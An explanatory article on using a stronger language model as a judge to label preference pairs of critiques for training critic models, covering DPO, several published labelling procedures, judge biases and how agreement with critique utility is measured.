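# Using a stronger model to choose between critiques of reasoning: how reliable the preference labels are

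## What is a preference label on critiques, and why let a stronger model assign it?

A preference label on critiques records which of two critiques of the same attempted solution is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels to train models that criticise faulty reasoning in mathematics, logic, code and similar tasks. People can assign the labels, or a program can derive them by checking answers. A second, stronger language model can also assign them cheaply, even for tasks where nobody can check the answer.

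Each critique is part of a loop in which a model attempts a problem, receives a critique describing what is wrong with the attempt and how to fix it, and then writes a revised solution, called the refinement. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI on an early version of this loop in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the setting was a video game, and the refinement placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

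Later work often involves three roles, now usually called by the names that Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) use in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*: actor, critic and judge. The actor writes the first solution and revises it after reading a critique. The critic, which is the model being trained, writes the critiques. The judge decides which of two texts is better. One model can fill more than one role. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) had small models criticise their own failed attempts, and this kind of critique is called a reflection. The judge is usually a much larger model than the critic. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both 2024 models, while the critics in the two studies had between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

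The choice between critiques can affect whether the actor corrects its mistake, as a small arithmetic problem shows. A tank holding 50 litres of water loses 20% of its contents, then gains 20% of what remains. The loss is 10 litres, which leaves 40, and 20% of 40 is 8, so the tank ends with 48 litres. Suppose the actor works out the loss correctly, but then adds 10 litres back and answers 50. The critic writes two critiques. Critique A says in one sentence that the second 20% applies to the 40 litres that remain, so the gain needs recalculating. Critique B takes three tidy paragraphs to restate the problem, praise the layout of the solution, and wrongly claim that the loss was miscalculated. An actor that follows A should arrive at 48. An actor that follows B will recalculate the loss, find 10 litres again, and probably repeat 50.

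### How a preference pair trains the critic

Critiques A and B form a preference pair once a labeller has marked one of them as chosen and the other as rejected. Older methods used such pairs in two stages, first fitting a separate model that scores texts (a reward model) and then training the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function could do the same work. Their method, DPO for short, is now a common way to train on preference pairs. Written for critiques, the loss is

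$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,c_w,\,c_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is the text that the critic reads, here the tank problem and the actor's solution;
- $c_w$ is the chosen critique and $c_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser");
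- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it;
- $\pi_\theta(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the critic, with its current parameters $\theta$, would write critique $c$ after reading $x$;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the critic from before this training;
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the critic must stay to the reference model;
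- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The formula rests on an assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every text has a hidden score $r$, and that a labeller prefers one text to another with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a model trained to maximise such a score, with a penalty for straying from the reference model, satisfies

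$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the problem and the solution but not on the critique. Both critiques in a pair respond to the same $x$, so this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the critic's own probabilities take the place of a reward model.

At the start of training the critic and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss on the tank pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If the labeller chose A, a training step changes the parameters to make A more probable and B less probable. The update is larger when the critic orders the pair badly. Its size is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of each critique, and this factor starts at 0.50. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-ratio of A by 5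 and lowered that of B by 5, the gap $\hat r_w-\hat r_l$ is 1, the loss on the pair is about 0.31, and the factor is about 0.27. If the labeller had chosen B, training would have made B more probable and A less probable in the same way, because the formula doesn't include the tank, the number 48 or whether a critique is true.

The loss also constrains only the gap between the two critiques. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls steadily while the probability of the preferred text also falls. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the chosen and rejected texts often become less probable together. It also shows that DPO has no preference signal for a text that appears in no pair. A critic therefore learns from the contrasts that the labels set up, so what it learns depends heavily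 on who or what assigns them.

### From human labels to AI feedback

In the first systems of this kind, people chose between the texts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically needed tens of thousands of human labels. Their team at Anthropic wanted to use fewer labels to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They gave a model a short list of written principles and had it use them to criticise and revise its own responses. In a later stage, the model compared two responses to the same prompt by answering a multiple-choice question about which better fitted a principle. Its answers replaced human labels for harmlessness, but the team still used human labels for helpfulness. The critiques helped produce better responses, but the AI labels ranked only the responses.

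Two 2023 papers supported using a strong model's labels in place of human ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that strong models agreed with human preferences on chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on human labels and on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled model's summaries to those of a baseline without this training 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-labelled model, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

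AI feedback has since become a default method in this kind of training, as Nathan Lambert's field-wide textbook genre of summary would have it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts AI feedback among the field's standard tools, but adds that human data is still used and that many companies still regard it as an advantage. A 2026 statistical survey with the same main title describes the switch to AI feedback as replacing a human's probability of preferring one text with an AI's. It then matters how closely the two probabilities match and how any mismatch affects the trained model.

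For summaries and chat, human preference is a reasonable standard for a judge to match, but critiques of reasoning can also be right or wrong. There is a correct answer to whether the second 20% applies to 40 litres or to 50, so a judge could agree with most human readers about critique B and still be wrong.

### Three sources of labels

| Source | What the label rests on | Where it is available | Main cost |
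|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | The problem, the solution and both critiques | Wherever annotators know the subject | Skilled working time |
| A judge | The same texts, plus the reference answer if the developer supplies it | Any task | A small fee per comparison |
| Correctness outcomes | Whether the refinement made with each critique is right | Tasks with a reference answer or a test | Computing time for the refinements |

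Human labels cost the most. The 2025 textbook puts a piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a piece of AI feedback at less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and between one and two cents for a synthetic one, which covers both writing the texts and labelling them with Qwen-3-32B. At those rates, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or, for helpfulness data, about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget where the researchers trained with each source, synthetic data did at least as well as human data, although a model also scored that comparison.

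These prices are for ordinary responses. Critiques of reasoning probably cost more, since an annotator has to work through the problem before deciding whether an objection holds. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where contractors examined computer code, the median task took 50 minutes, and some contractors clearly lacked the knowledge the task required. Human-written critiques are even scarcer. *EnGRICH* (2026) is designed for training data in which only a small fraction of examples have one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say most datasets have none because they are expensive and vary in quality.

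Human and AI labels also differ in their errors. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. A tired annotator might pick critique B one day and A the next, but over thousands of pairs such errors partly cancel. A judge that favors polished writing would pick the more polished critique nearly every time. Banerjee and colleagues asked Qwen-3-32B for 32 verdicts on each pair, and on helpfulness data 91.9% of the verdicts matched the majority for their pair. They note that this consistency does not show that a judge shares human preferences.

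Preference labels can be based on correctness outcomes instead of a model's opinion. The actor revises its solution once with each critique, and a program compares the results with the reference answer or runs the code against tests. If the correct answer is 48, and critique A leads to 48 while critique B leads to 50, A becomes the chosen critique. The program checks the result but doesn't evaluate the critique's text. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that outcomes alone can let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement, and adds a separate test of whether the critique is useful guidance. For example, a capable actor might ignore critique B's advice, notice the real mistake while recalculating, and answer 48 anyway.

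In that case, the outcome check can't rank the two critiques, because both led to a right answer. A judge can still prefer A for naming the true error. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick the better of two reflections when both had preceded a correct refinement. The outcome check also can't be used for a broader set of tasks, such as essays, research reports and advice, because they have no reference answer. For these, the choice is between human annotators and a judge, and it usually depends on cost.

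A judge that reads only the critiques also misses how much they help the actor. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced small critics with larger ones on writing tasks, keeping the first draft and the actor fixed. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, scored the larger critics' critiques higher, but the actor's revisions hardly improved on average. When Kim and colleagues instead kept the critique fixed and used a larger actor, the revisions improved substantially. Because a critique's usefulness depends partly on the actor, they had their judge read the revision as well.

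### The assumption behind the practice

Letting a stronger model choose between critiques makes sense only if a model that reasons better is also better at judging critiques. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that GPT-4o is better at reflection, and they let it label the pairs on that basis. Bai and colleagues set a similar condition for AI supervision in general, requiring that the supervisor's ability keep pace with the actor's and that the supervisor stay aligned with its designers' intentions.

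There are grounds for the assumption, since checking is often easier than doing. Saunders and colleagues based their work on the idea that a person can verify a reported bug more easily than find one. They also found that larger models generally write more helpful critiques. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored 46.2% on its second attempt at LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, when it used GPT-4o's reflections, and 36.2% when it used its own. This is evidence that GPT-4o wrote better reflections, but it does not show whether GPT-4o could pick the better of two reflections it didn't write.

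Other results suggest that a model can be better at recognizing a flawed answer than at explaining the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. Wang and colleagues studied models that write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. By their measure, which compared the critiques with human ones, 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet came with a flawed critique. Lee and colleagues found that a labeller no larger than the model in training still produced useful labels for summaries, so a larger labeller may not always be necessary.

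A judge that can solve the tank problem will get 48. To prefer critique A, it must also trace the actor's answer of 50 to an error in the second step, recognize that B places the error in the first, and give that more weight than B's length and polish. Li and colleagues included the correct answer in GPT-4o's instructions, so the model did not have to calculate it but still had to compare the critiques.

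## How does a judge label a pair of critiques, step by step?

Before a judge can compare two critiques, a developer needs a wrong solution, several critiques of it and, in most procedures, the refinements that followed. Li and colleagues describe how ReflectEvo produces each of these and publish the judge's full instructions, so a reader can trace a label from a failed question to the mark "chosen".

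### From a failed question to a pair of reflections

The ReflectEvo questions come from LogiQA, from MATH (competition mathematics), from MBPP (short Python programming tasks) and from 14 parts of BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and comprehension tests. One small model acts as both actor and critic. Li and colleagues ran the procedure with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

1. The model reasons through a question and gives an answer. A program compares the answer with the reference answer and returns only "correct" or "incorrect".
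2. If the answer is wrong, the model writes reflections on it. Each instruction for a reflection has three parts: check the failed solution, locate the error and its likely cause, and outline a correction. Li and colleagues wrote two, eight and two versions of these parts, which combine into 32 instructions, and drew five or six of the 32 for each dataset. The model writes two reflections per instruction, so a failed solution gets ten or twelve.
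3. After each reflection the model revises its solution once, and the program checks the new answer.

The instructions forbid the model to state the answer and threaten it with punishment for exceeding 100 words. The reflections still average 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 100 English words normally take up fewer than that. Only 13.9% of the reflections were followed by a correct answer, ranging from 4.3% on questions about a given passage to 40.0% on causal reasoning.

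Li and colleagues put every reflection that preceded a correct answer into a set called $\mathcal{D}^{+}$. To make a judge pair, GPT-4o compares two reflections from this set that concern the same failed solution and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A program builds outcome pairs without GPT-4o by pairing a reflection that led to a correct answer with one that led to an incorrect answer.

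| Source of questions | Reflections in $\mathcal{D}^{+}$ | Judge pairs | Outcome pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 25,371 | 59,870 | 152,475 |
| MATH | 13,796 | 28,225 | 50,946 |
| BIG-bench | 20,410 | 30,909 | 70,672 |
| MBPP | 1,151 | 2,609 | 5,365 |
| Total | 60,728 | 121,613 | 279,458 |

The three totals add up to 461,799, the full size of the dataset, so GPT-4o's choices account for about a quarter of it. There are more outcome pairs partly because each one matches a successful reflection with a failed one, while a judge pair needs two successes. If 4 of 12 reflections on a solution succeed, there are 4 × 8 = 32 possible outcome pairs but only 6 possible judge pairs. If only one succeeds, there are 11 possible outcome pairs and no judge pairs.

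There are twice as many judge pairs as reflections in $\mathcal{D}^{+}$, so on average each reflection appears in about four pairs. GPT-4o's labels could therefore rank one reflection above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Li and colleagues don't report checking for such cycles. The two reflections in a pair may also respond to different instructions, such as one to recheck the arithmetic and another to recheck the format.

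### What GPT-4o's choice can add

Both critiques in a pair that GPT-4o judges have already led to a correct answer, so its label adds only information that a single correctness check doesn't provide.

Testing each reflection with a single refinement doesn't show how reliably the reflection works. A reflection's critique utility is the probability that a refinement made with it is correct. If one reflection has a utility of 0.9 and another 0.2, the chance that both succeed on one try is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. When that happens, both enter $\mathcal{D}^{+}$ on equal terms, although one is far more useful. A judge that recognises the better one adds the missing information. Generating 20 refinements with each reflection could also provide it, at about 18 correct answers for the first and 4 for the second, but would take more computing.

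The check also doesn't show whether the reflection is true, and more revisions wouldn't settle that directly. A judge can settle it if it reads the reflection closely enough to catch a false diagnosis.

GPT-4o would not normally judge the water-tank critiques from the previous section, because only critique A, which names the real error, leads the actor to answer 48. It would compare them only if the actor, given critique B, ignored the false complaint about the loss and also answered 48.

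### The judge prompt

Suppose that has happened. GPT-4o receives a short introduction describing it as an assistant that evaluates reflections on a failed attempt, followed by five items:

- the question about the tank;
- the correct answer, 48 litres;
- the failed attempt, which subtracts 10 litres, adds 10 back and arrives at 50;
- critique A, under the label "Student A";
- critique B, under the label "Student B".

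Li and colleagues ask GPT-4o which student's reflection is better. It must reply with only "Student A" or "Student B". That student's critique becomes the chosen text.

GPT-4o can test critique A against the reference answer by adding 20% of 40 to 40, which gives 48, but that match doesn't identify the faulty step. If the loss had been 12 litres instead of 10, the actor's method of adding 10 back would also have given 48, so critique B's diagnosis seems to fit the reference answer too. To reject it, GPT-4o has to check that 20% of 50 is 10.

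The prompt doesn't define "better" beyond describing the reflections as diagnosing possible reasons for the failure or devising a better plan. A judge could fairly reward an accurate diagnosis, a practical plan, or a thorough and well-organised text. The instructions don't require GPT-4o to reject a reflection that contains a false statement. GPT-4o also isn't told that both revised solutions were correct, and it doesn't receive the solutions themselves, so it can't check whether the actor followed a reflection or ignored it.

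Li and colleagues tell the judge "Do NOT say both/neither are good," which rules out ties and gives every comparison a label. When two reflections make the same correct point in different words, the label may depend on style or chance, but DPO gives it the same weight as a label that separates a true diagnosis from a false one. When both diagnoses are false, the judge still has to pick a winner, and training favors that reflection over the other.

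Because GPT-4o isn't allowed to give explanations, it can't write out the two calculations for the tank and compare them with the critiques before choosing. Short replies lower the cost of 121,613 comparisons, but they leave no record of why GPT-4o made each choice. A developer who later finds a bad label can't tell whether GPT-4o misread the arithmetic or preferred the tidier text.

Order matters as well, because judges can show position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears. The usual precaution is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time. GPT-4o might answer "Student A", the label for whichever critique comes first, both times. It has then chosen a different critique each time, and the developer can drop the pair or record a tie. Li and colleagues report no such repeat, and no check of the labels by people. A second pass over all the judge pairs would have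 been inexpensive, costing at most about $1,200 at less than a cent per piece of AI feedback.

### Scoring critiques against planted errors

A judge can also score each critique separately, and a developer can then pair a high-scoring critique with a low-scoring one. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had GPT-4o insert one to five false details into each correct answer. In one example, GPT-4o replaced the metal structure supporting a market sign with a giant golden octopus. GLM-4V-9B, GPT-4o mini and MiniCPM-V then critiqued the altered answers.

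Because the errors were planted, Zhang and colleagues could compare each critique with a known list. Their score is

$$\text{Score}=\frac{|G\cap C|}{|G\cup C|}+\alpha\times\text{GPT}$$

where $G$ is the set of planted errors, $C$ is the set of errors that the critique names, and GPT is a score from 0 to 10 that GPT-4o assigns. The fraction is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of errors found in both sets by the number found in either. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each of the two terms runs from 0 to 1.

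The Jaccard index penalises both missed errors and false alarms. If there are three planted errors, a critique that names exactly those three scores 1. A critique that names all three but adds two false complaints scores 3/5, or 0.60. One that names only two and makes no false complaints scores 2/3, or about 0.67. Zhang and colleagues included this term because longer critiques are more likely to contain unnecessary complaints. The chosen critiques in their data are still longer, averaging 60 tokens against 49 for the rejected ones. This could be a sign of length bias, or naming more real errors could simply take more words.

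GPT-4o uses a checklist to reach its own score. It answers yes-or-no questions about whether the critique found all the errors, whether the errors it named were genuine, how precisely it described them and how useful it was overall. It then writes a brief explanation and gives the score. This score has a weight of 0.1, so one point is worth 0.1, which is enough to reverse the order of the critiques that scored 0.60 and 0.67.

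The formula would treat the tank pair very differently than the ReflectEvo prompt would. If the only error is the second 20%, critique A names only that error and gets a Jaccard index of 1. Critique B misses it and names a false one, so its index is 0. Even if GPT-4o gave B the full 10 points and A none, they would tie at 1, so good writing can't make a wholly wrong diagnosis outscore a wholly correct one. But the formula requires knowing where the error is, and a developer who collects a model's natural mistakes usually has only the correct final answer.

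Zhang and colleagues built 29,012 pairs this way. They don't report testing other values of $\alpha$ or removing either term, so we can't tell from their results how much GPT-4o's judgments contributed to the labels. Their ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, test the effects of the trained critic and the prompt. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 61.4% alone, 61.8% with the special prompt but no critique, 63.4% when it refined its answers with an untrained critic, and 73.2% with the trained one.

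### Judging a critique point by point

A critique may contain both true and false objections, and a single verdict on the whole critique doesn't show which are which. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each objection separately. Their procedure, MultiCritique, covers 10,700 requests from 123 kinds of task, and most requests have three responses of differing quality. GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat each criticise every response in a list of points. Each point gives a flaw's location, a description of it, the criterion it violates, a severity rating and a suggested revision.

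GPT-4 then reads all the critiques together and sorts each point into one of seven categories. Human annotators had defined the categories and given each a severity score:

| GPT-4's finding about a point | Severity score |
|---|---|
| The point is accurate and its suggestion helpful | 0 |
| The criticised passage has no flaw | 5 |
| The flaw belongs under a different criterion, or the criterion doesn't exist | 2 |
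| The rating of how serious the flaw is is wrong | 1 |
| The description of the flaw is unreasonable or inaccurate | 4 |
| The suggested revision is unreasonable or introduces an error | 4 |
| The suggested revision is reasonable but unhelpful | 1 |

A critique's total is the sum of its scores, and a lower total is better. Two critiques form a preference pair only if their totals differ by more than 5. GPT-4 also merges the sound points from all four critiques into a summary, which enters the comparison with a total of 0 by definition.

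On this scale the tank pair would probably be discarded. Critique A makes one correct point and has a total of 0. If critique B's complaint about the loss counts as one point, B gets a 5 for criticising a correct step. The difference is exactly 5, which is not enough to keep the pair. If B had split the same mistake into two points, one about the loss and one about the 40 litres that remain, its total would be 10 and the pair would be kept. Six true points that each misjudge how serious a flaw is would total 6, so they would count against a critique more than one criticism of a correct step.

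The threshold removes close calls, where the judge's labels are most likely to be arbitrary. However, none of the seven categories covers a flaw that a critique fails to mention, so a critique that makes one safe remark and overlooks the main error can have a perfect total. This scoring therefore favours caution over completeness, whereas the Jaccard index in Critic-V penalises both incorrect remarks and missed flaws.

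Lan and colleagues expected GPT-4 to sort some critiques wrongly, so they added a test based on refinements. For each critique, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each revised the response eight times, making 32 revisions. A reward model, InternLM2-20B-reward, scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where a program checked the final answers. The researchers kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 preferred led to the higher average score, which left 19,700 pairs. In mathematics, this average directly estimates critique utility. When they trained a critic without this filter, GPT-4 rated its critiques below those the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

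Critiques of mathematics and code are harder to label. GPT-4 writes a reference response for most tasks, but Lan and colleagues left it empty for these two because it made the critiques less varied. GPT-4 therefore had to judge objections to a calculation without an answer to compare them with. It also judged its own critiques alongside those of the other three models, which could have introduced self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote.

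Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title, with some evidence of how much the labels depend on GPT-4. On 200 samples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4 about whether a critique point was correct 71% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did so 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using either model instead of GPT-4 would therefore have changed the finding on more than a quarter of the points. Three human annotators also rated how serious the flaws in the original responses were on 200 samples. Their agreement with the models' ratings was 0.77, against 0.25 for guessing, but this figure doesn't measure how well GPT-4 sorted critique points into the seven categories.

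### Using the judge only where outcomes tie

A more recent procedure uses the judge only for cases that a correctness check can't decide, and then adds people. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, trained UnifiedReward-Flex to compare two generated images or videos. The model writes an evaluation under several headings and names a winner. Its preference pairs consist of these evaluations, which are similar to critiques, and the human preference recorded for each pair of images or videos replaces the reference answer.

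For each item, the model in training writes two evaluations, and the label depends on their verdicts:

- If only one evaluation names the winner that people preferred, it becomes the chosen text.
- If both name the wrong winner, the pair is of no use, and Wang and colleagues discard it.
- If both name the right winner, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, compares their reasoning and picks one. People then verify the choice.

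GPT-5.2 judges evaluations on whether they adapt their criteria to the particular image and support them with what is visible. As in ReflectEvo, it compares only pairs in which both texts reached the correct conclusion. The human check is new, and it is feasible partly because there are few pairs to check. Wang and colleagues had used 90,000 of their 100,000 image and video pairs in an earlier stage of training, which left about 10,000 for this one. GPT-4o made more than ten times as many comparisons for ReflectEvo.

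The judged pairs appear to have helped. When Wang and colleagues left out the pairs in which both verdicts were right, the trained model's accuracy on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower. This is better evidence for a judge's contribution than Critic-V offers, because the comparison isolates the pairs that the judge labelled. However, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from GPT-5.2's choices, the human corrections, or the extra training data. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often people overturned GPT-5.2's choices, which would have shown how good its labels were before correction.

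GPT-5.2 also wrote the example evaluations from which UnifiedReward-Flex first learned to write its own. If GPT-5.2 has a self-preference as a judge, it might pick the evaluation closest to its own style, and a human verifier who finds both evaluations acceptable would have little reason to object.

### Design choices compared

A judge that compares two critiques directly can notice small differences between them, but their order may bias its choice. Scoring each critique separately avoids this position bias, though critiques of unequal quality may get the same score. A reference answer helps in either format, especially if it identifies the error as well as the final result. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict makes each label more expensive and lets the developer inspect the reasoning.

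| Design choice | ReflectEvo | Critic-V | MultiCritique | UnifiedReward-Flex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
| Pairwise or scored | Pairwise | Each critique scored, then ranked | Each point scored, then totals compared | Pairwise |
| Reference answer | Correct answer shown | Planted errors known | GPT-4's own reference response; none for mathematics and code | Human preference decides whether the judge is needed |
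| Ties | Forbidden | Equal scores possible; handling not reported | No pair unless totals differ by more than 5 | No tie option |
| One order or both | No reversal reported | Not applicable to separate scores | All critiques shown together; no reordering reported | No reversal reported |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Forbidden | Checklist and brief explanation | Analysis of each point | Not reported |
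| Check on correctness | Both reflections must precede a right answer | Comparison with planted errors | 32 revisions per critique | Both verdicts must match the human preference |
| Human check of the judge's choice | None reported | None reported | None reported for the pairs | Yes |

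## How is agreement between labels and correctness measured?

Researchers check a judge's label against three external standards: whether the critique's claims are true, whether its verdict on the solution is right, and whether the actor's refinement is correct. The same label can agree with one standard and conflict with another.

### Three standards for one label

The verdict is the critique's overall ruling that a solution is right or wrong. In the water-tank pair, critiques A and B both reject the answer of 50 litres, so both verdicts are right and this standard can't rank them. The other two standards favour A. Two more critiques of the same solution, C and D, show further ways for the standards to separate:

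| Critique of the answer 50 | Are its claims true? | Is its verdict right? | Does the actor reach 48? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the second 20% applies to the 40 litres that remain | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| B: three tidy paragraphs that blame the loss | No, the main claim is false | Yes | Only if the actor finds the real mistake itself |
| C: the loss of 10 litres is right, so the answer is right | Yes about the loss | No | Unlikely |
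| D: the answer should be 48 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by copying |

Truth is the hardest of the three to check, because a person or a model has to read the critique. Critic-V avoided some of this work by planting known errors. *EnGRICH* compares generated critiques with human ones and, in a separate test, has two other models revise answers. A close match to a human critique doesn't fully show whether the critique contains anything a model can use to revise an answer.

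Checking a critic's verdict on a solution requires only a reference answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the verdict matches whether the solution is actually correct. *DeepCritic* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the critic must name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones, so a critic that marks every solution wrong scores zero.

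The obvious measure for refinements is the change in the actor's accuracy, but this combines two opposite effects. In a *DeepCritic* test on 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revised its solutions using its own critiques. It corrected wrong answers on 0.8% of the problems and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 2.6%, so its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Experiments confirm that the standards can conflict. Xi and colleagues trained a small critic, Qwen2.5-3B, on school mathematics with rewards based only on the actor's answers. Depending on the reward, the critic became too willing to either leave answers alone or change them, so its verdicts improved on one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and got worse on the other. *RefCritic* (2025) uses separate rewards for accurate verdicts and successful refinements.

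Human preference for a critique is also a poor guide to its effect. Yu and colleagues asked people to compare their critic with three others on 200 responses, and measured its lead as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Its leads over the three rivals were 8.5, 31 and 50.5 points when people compared the critiques, but 20.5, 22.5 and 19.5 points when they compared the refinements that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote with those critiques. The rival that trailed least on critiques was no closer on refinements than the one that trailed most.

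### Critique utility and the agreement rate

To estimate critique utility, the probability that a refinement made with a critique is correct, a developer has the actor write $M$ refinements with the same critique $c$ and takes the proportion that are right:

$$\hat U(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\,y_j\text{ is correct}\,]$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th refinement, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

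Yu and colleagues introduced a more general form of the measure, the probability that a judge prefers the refinement to the first solution, and used it as the reward in their training method, RCO. A preferred refinement scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. They sampled five refinements per critique and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare each with the first solution in both orders, giving ten verdicts. The critique's utility is the average score, so six wins, two ties and two losses would give 0.7. This version works for essays and advice, but it depends on a judge's preferences, so checking judge labels against it would measure whether two sets of judgments agree, and both could be wrong.

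Estimates of a critique's utility from a few refinements are rough. For a true utility of $p$ and $n$ refinements, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the formula for a proportion that *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses for its error bars. If the true utility is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five refinements, 0.17 with eight and 0.09 with 32.

The agreement rate is the proportion of pairs in which the critique that the judge chose has the higher utility:

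$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,U(c_{w,i})>U(c_{l,i})\,\right]$$

The sum covers the $N$ pairs whose two utilities differ, and $c_{w,i}$ and $c_{l,i}$ are the chosen and rejected critiques in pair $i$. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) reports a closely related rate. Several evaluation methods each chose the better of two critiques, GPT-4 used each critique to write a refinement, and GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the refinements. The more often the refinement from the chosen critique won, the more reliable the method's choices were.

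### The ceiling on measured agreement

Nobody observes the true utilities, so in practice a developer compares judge labels with the estimated order. Even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes wherever that order is wrong.

Suppose critique A has a utility of 0.6 and critique B has 0.4, and the actor writes one refinement with each. The probability that A's refinement is right and B's is wrong is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4), or 36%. The probability of the reverse is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6), or 16%. In the other 48% of cases, the refinements are both right or both wrong, so the critiques can't be ranked by outcome. A perfect judge always chooses A, so when only one refinement is right, the judge agrees with the outcome 36/(36 + 16), or 69%, of the time.

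More refinements raise this ceiling. With eight for each critique, the winner is the critique with more correct refinements. The calculation is easier if we count A's successes and B's failures together, since each has a probability of 0.6. A leads B exactly when this combined count, out of 16, is more than 8:

$$P(\text{A leads})=\sum_{k=9}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{16-k}\approx 0.716$$

The same sum from 0 to 7 gives the probability that B leads, about 0.142, and the term for 8 gives the probability of a tie, also about 0.142. With ties excluded, the ceiling is 0.716/(0.716 + 0.142), or 83%.

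| Refinements per critique | A leads | B leads | Tie | Ceiling in decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 16.0% | 48.0% | 69% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 83% |
| 32 | 93.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 96% |

The ceiling also depends on how far apart the two critiques are in utility. With one refinement each, it is 97% when their utilities are 0.9 and 0.2, but only 60% when they are 0.55 and 0.45. Any judge will therefore have low measured agreement on a set made up mostly of close pairs.

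Measured agreement also understates an imperfect judge's accuracy, for the same reason. Suppose the critiques in every pair have utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a judge picks the better one 80% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to chance variation in the actor's refinements, its measured agreement will be 62% with one refinement per critique and 70% with eight. Two studies could therefore report quite different figures for the same judge if one sampled more refinements per critique.

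### Why a correct refinement is an imperfect standard

Sampling more refinements reduces the effect of luck, but the result still depends on the actor as well as the critique.

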